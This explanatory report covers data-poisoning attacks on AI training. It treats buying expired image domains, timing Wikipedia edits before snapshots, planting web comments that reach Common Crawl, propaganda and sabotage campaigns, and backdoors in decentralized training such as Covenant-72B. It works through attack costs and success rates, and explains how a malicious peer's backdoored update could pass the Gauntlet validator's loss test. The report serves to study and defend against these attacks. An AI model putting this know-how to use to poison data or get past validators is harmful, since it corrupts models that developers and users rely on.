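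The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, so the attacker must find domains whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains that together cost at most $1,000. They then trained an open version of CLIP on the altered copy. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time, although the poisoned pictures made up only 0.00025% of the data. Attacks meant to make an image generator's safety filter block a harmless picture succeeded more than 90% of the time.

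The team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded these lists. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only a "not found" message.

They also checked whether anyone had already used the method by looking for changed pictures on domains that had changed owners. Among the Conceptual Captions 3M domains with more than ten pictures, they found one such case, and the new owner was serving advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but about 183 million of its pictures had changed in some way and they inspected only a few thousand domains. The search would also have missed an attacker who hacked a website without buying its domain.

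The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of a file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash of every original picture, and the download program discards pictures that do not match. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. However, websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, which also changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the pictures still online. It would also accept any picture that was already malicious when the maintainer collected it.

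### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit that is online at the time of a snapshot stays in that snapshot even after editors revert it.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, the English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, at a similar speed each time. If $t_i$ is the time at which a program copies article $i$ and $t_0$ is the start of the snapshot, an attacker can estimate

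$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. If a program copied an article nine hours after the last snapshot began, it will probably do so nine hours into the next one. Most of these predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

The attacker must edit late enough that the change is not reverted before the snapshot, but early enough to be included in it. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Taking both risks into account, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would enter the snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team based these estimates on past edit records because they judged it unethical to vandalise articles. The estimates leave out bans and limits on how fast one user can edit, which would make a large attack much harder.

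Wikipedia could copy articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. With an average review time of 2.5 hours, this would protect about 90% of them from a single mistimed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

### Comments on other people's websites

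Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind a recent version of the open model OLMo. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach this larger body of text by posting comments on ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in the training data as a product of three probabilities:

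| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The program that extracts the page's text keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The figure in the first row comes from 181,857 archived pages. The other two come from Graf and colleagues' test of poisoned comments in copies of real pages. OLMo filtered pages in three stages. General rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, an English-language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder. The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%.

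If 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages succeed, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section, and the attacker would skip the rest. Automated software could post 6,300 comments.

Several things could make the attack harder than this. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. Graf and colleagues did not post on live sites, so their estimate leaves out moderators and spam filters. It also assumes the crawler visits the page after the comment appears. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were far longer, so 250 comments might not be enough to plant the same backdoor.

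Asking a language model to reword comments to pass the filters did not significantly improve their survival. Advertisements were useless as a route into the scraped data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, no advertiser's text reached the part of the page that a crawler reads.

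Developers could remove comments before training, though this would also discard useful discussions. The 5.5% survival rate applies to one open set of filters, and companies with secret filters may remove more or less.

### Propaganda and sabotage campaigns

Some outsiders have already placed unwanted material in the archives that developers use. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. According to the lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

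To test whether such material reaches a model, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The researchers could not run the test on Pravda because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended.

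DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result is good evidence that the model was trained on the article or a copy of it, but it does not show that the article changed the model's answers to ordinary questions, or that RT wrote it with language models in mind. The failure with Reliable Russian News is just as hard to interpret, since a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

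Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that Poison Fountain, an open attempt at sabotage, began in January 2026 and supplies website owners with an endless stream of faulty code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Its anonymous backers reportedly work for major US AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities opposed to AI, explains that participating websites forward crawlers' requests to the project's server. The developer can therefore change the poison on all these sites at once, and had announced 11 new versions of the generator. The study concludes that this kind of poisoning depends on a few developers, while most community members only promote, discuss or question it.

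None of these accounts shows that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. It also has a different aim from a backdoor attack, which may need only a few hundred documents. Faulty code without a trigger has to compete with all the working code in the training data, so its effect probably depends on its share of that data. Developers can also run or test code before training on it.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a campaign on the Reddit forum r/poison once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that President Trump had died. This apparently did not happen through training. A search summary can draw on web pages retrieved when a user asks a question, so a false page can introduce an error within hours, and the operator can fix it by blocking the page.

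### A language model trained by strangers

Some projects let outsiders contribute directly to training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that at least 70 participants, called peers, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Peers could join without approval, but each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, a considerable expense.

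The procedure resembles federated averaging, with 30 training steps per round and compressed updates. The main difference is that the organisers assign peers public web text to train on, so the organisers can check an update against the data that should have produced it. A program called a validator runs these checks with a scoring system named Gauntlet, which pays peers in cryptocurrency according to their scores.

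Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet in an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Its central test measures how much a peer's update $\Delta$ lowers the loss on a sample of data $D$:

$$\text{score}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D),$$

where $\theta$ is the current model and $\beta$ is a small step size. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after it, the score is 0.002. A harmful update usually gets a negative score.

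This test alone would not stop a peer from copying someone else's update and collecting the payment. The validator therefore calculates the score twice, once on the data it assigned to that peer and once on random data. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on others, so an honest peer should do better on its assigned data. The validator keeps a running average for each peer:

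$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{score}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}\big).$$

The setting $\gamma$ determines how slowly the average changes. The average rises towards 1 for a peer that does the assigned work and stays near 0 for a copier, whose update has no special connection to the assigned text. The same check catches someone who registers several times and submits the same update under each name.

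Scores vary widely from round to round, and in the earlier run the validator had time to evaluate only five peers per round. It therefore used the scores only to rank those five, and used OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to combine the rankings over time into a rating for each peer. A peer's overall score was its rating multiplied by $\mu$. The validator also ran quicker checks on more peers, and cut a peer's $\mu$ by a quarter whenever its update was late, had the wrong format or came from an outdated model.

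In each round, the system averages the updates from the highest-scoring peers, up to 20 in Covenant-72B. Before averaging, it scales the updates relative to their median length, which gives much the same protection as norm-bounding. With 17 contributors, if the system shrinks a peer's oversized update to the median length, that peer can move the model by only a seventeenth of that length.

The finished model was about as good as older models of similar size from conventional data centres. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, but did worse on some other tests. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark likened it to a model users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. So no attacker ruined the run, but a small loss of quality would be hard to recognise without a clean run for comparison. Late in training, progress stalled until the team applied the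 combined updates in smaller steps. Nothing suggests an attack caused the stall, but a mild attack could look the same.

### Recorded misbehaviour and what a loss test can miss

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, and 16.9 had theirs included in the combined update. The difference of 7.5 is not a count of attacks, because the organisers deliberately attracted more peers than they had places for, and the validator also rejected updates that were merely poor or failed a technical check. The Covenant-72B report mentions submissions "suspected of copying" but does not say how many there were or whether anyone confirmed the suspicion. The earlier paper reports that giving all updates equal length greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious peers, but it also gives no figures.

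One would expect copying from people who want payment without doing the work. Gauntlet also discourages peers from splitting their computing power among many accounts, because payments rise with the square of a peer's score. These incentives have less influence on an attacker who wants to tamper with the model rather than earn money. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious peers and that one bad update can do damage before a peer's score falls. Their simulations covered a peer that trained on extra data and one that fell behind, but no deliberate attacker.

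A backdoor could pass the loss test because the validator measures loss on ordinary text. Suppose a malicious peer trains on its assigned data and adds some examples with a trigger. Its update is then roughly the sum of an honest part $h$ and a backdoor part $b$. For a small step,

$$\text{score}(h+b, D) \approx \beta\,\nabla L(\theta, D)\cdot h + \beta\,\nabla L(\theta, D)\cdot b .$$

If the trigger does not occur in $D$, the second term may be close to zero, and the peer gets almost the same score as an honest one. The peer also passes the comparison of assigned and random data, because it did train on its assigned data. Good rankings would then keep its updates in the average, round after round.

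An attacker might need little poisoned data. A Covenant-72B peer processed 5,760 text sequences per round, so replacing 1% of them would add about 58 poisoned sequences per round and more than 250 over five rounds. Nobody has shown that this is enough to backdoor a model with 72 billion parameters, and the heavy compression of updates might weaken the backdoor. But one peer among 17 supplies about 6% of the averaged update, almost 600 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning on phones.

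Open participation has one advantage for investigators. Peers share their updates through online storage, which creates time-stamped records of contributions, according to templarresearch in the project's own newsletter, *checkpoint one*. If someone later discovered a backdoor and the updates were still available, an investigator could work out which peers had pushed the model towards it.

Another open run relied more on checking participants' software. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics processors. To prevent malicious behaviour, a central service verified each machine's software package before admitting the machine. If the check works, participants can run only the genuine program, but they own the machines and may find ways to deceive the check.

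### Phone keyboards, hospitals and banks

The attacks on federated learning in the earlier sections were all simulated, so they do not show whether anyone has poisoned a production model trained on phones or by hospitals or banks. A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that nobody has.

An operator may be unable to tell that an attack took place. If a keyboard model predicts slightly worse than it should, the cause could be an attack, a change in users' language or a poor training setting. A backdoor is even harder to notice. If its trigger occurs in one of every million messages, a test on 100,000 messages has only about a 10% chance of including it. Users who see one strange suggestion are unlikely to suspect an attack, and a company or hospital that discovers an attack may prefer to fix the problem without disclosing it.

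Privacy protections also remove the evidence needed to trace an attack. Carlini and colleagues could search for past attacks on image datasets because they had records of the original pictures to compare with the current ones. With secure aggregation, an operator who discovers a backdoor years later has no record of which phone or hospital sent it.
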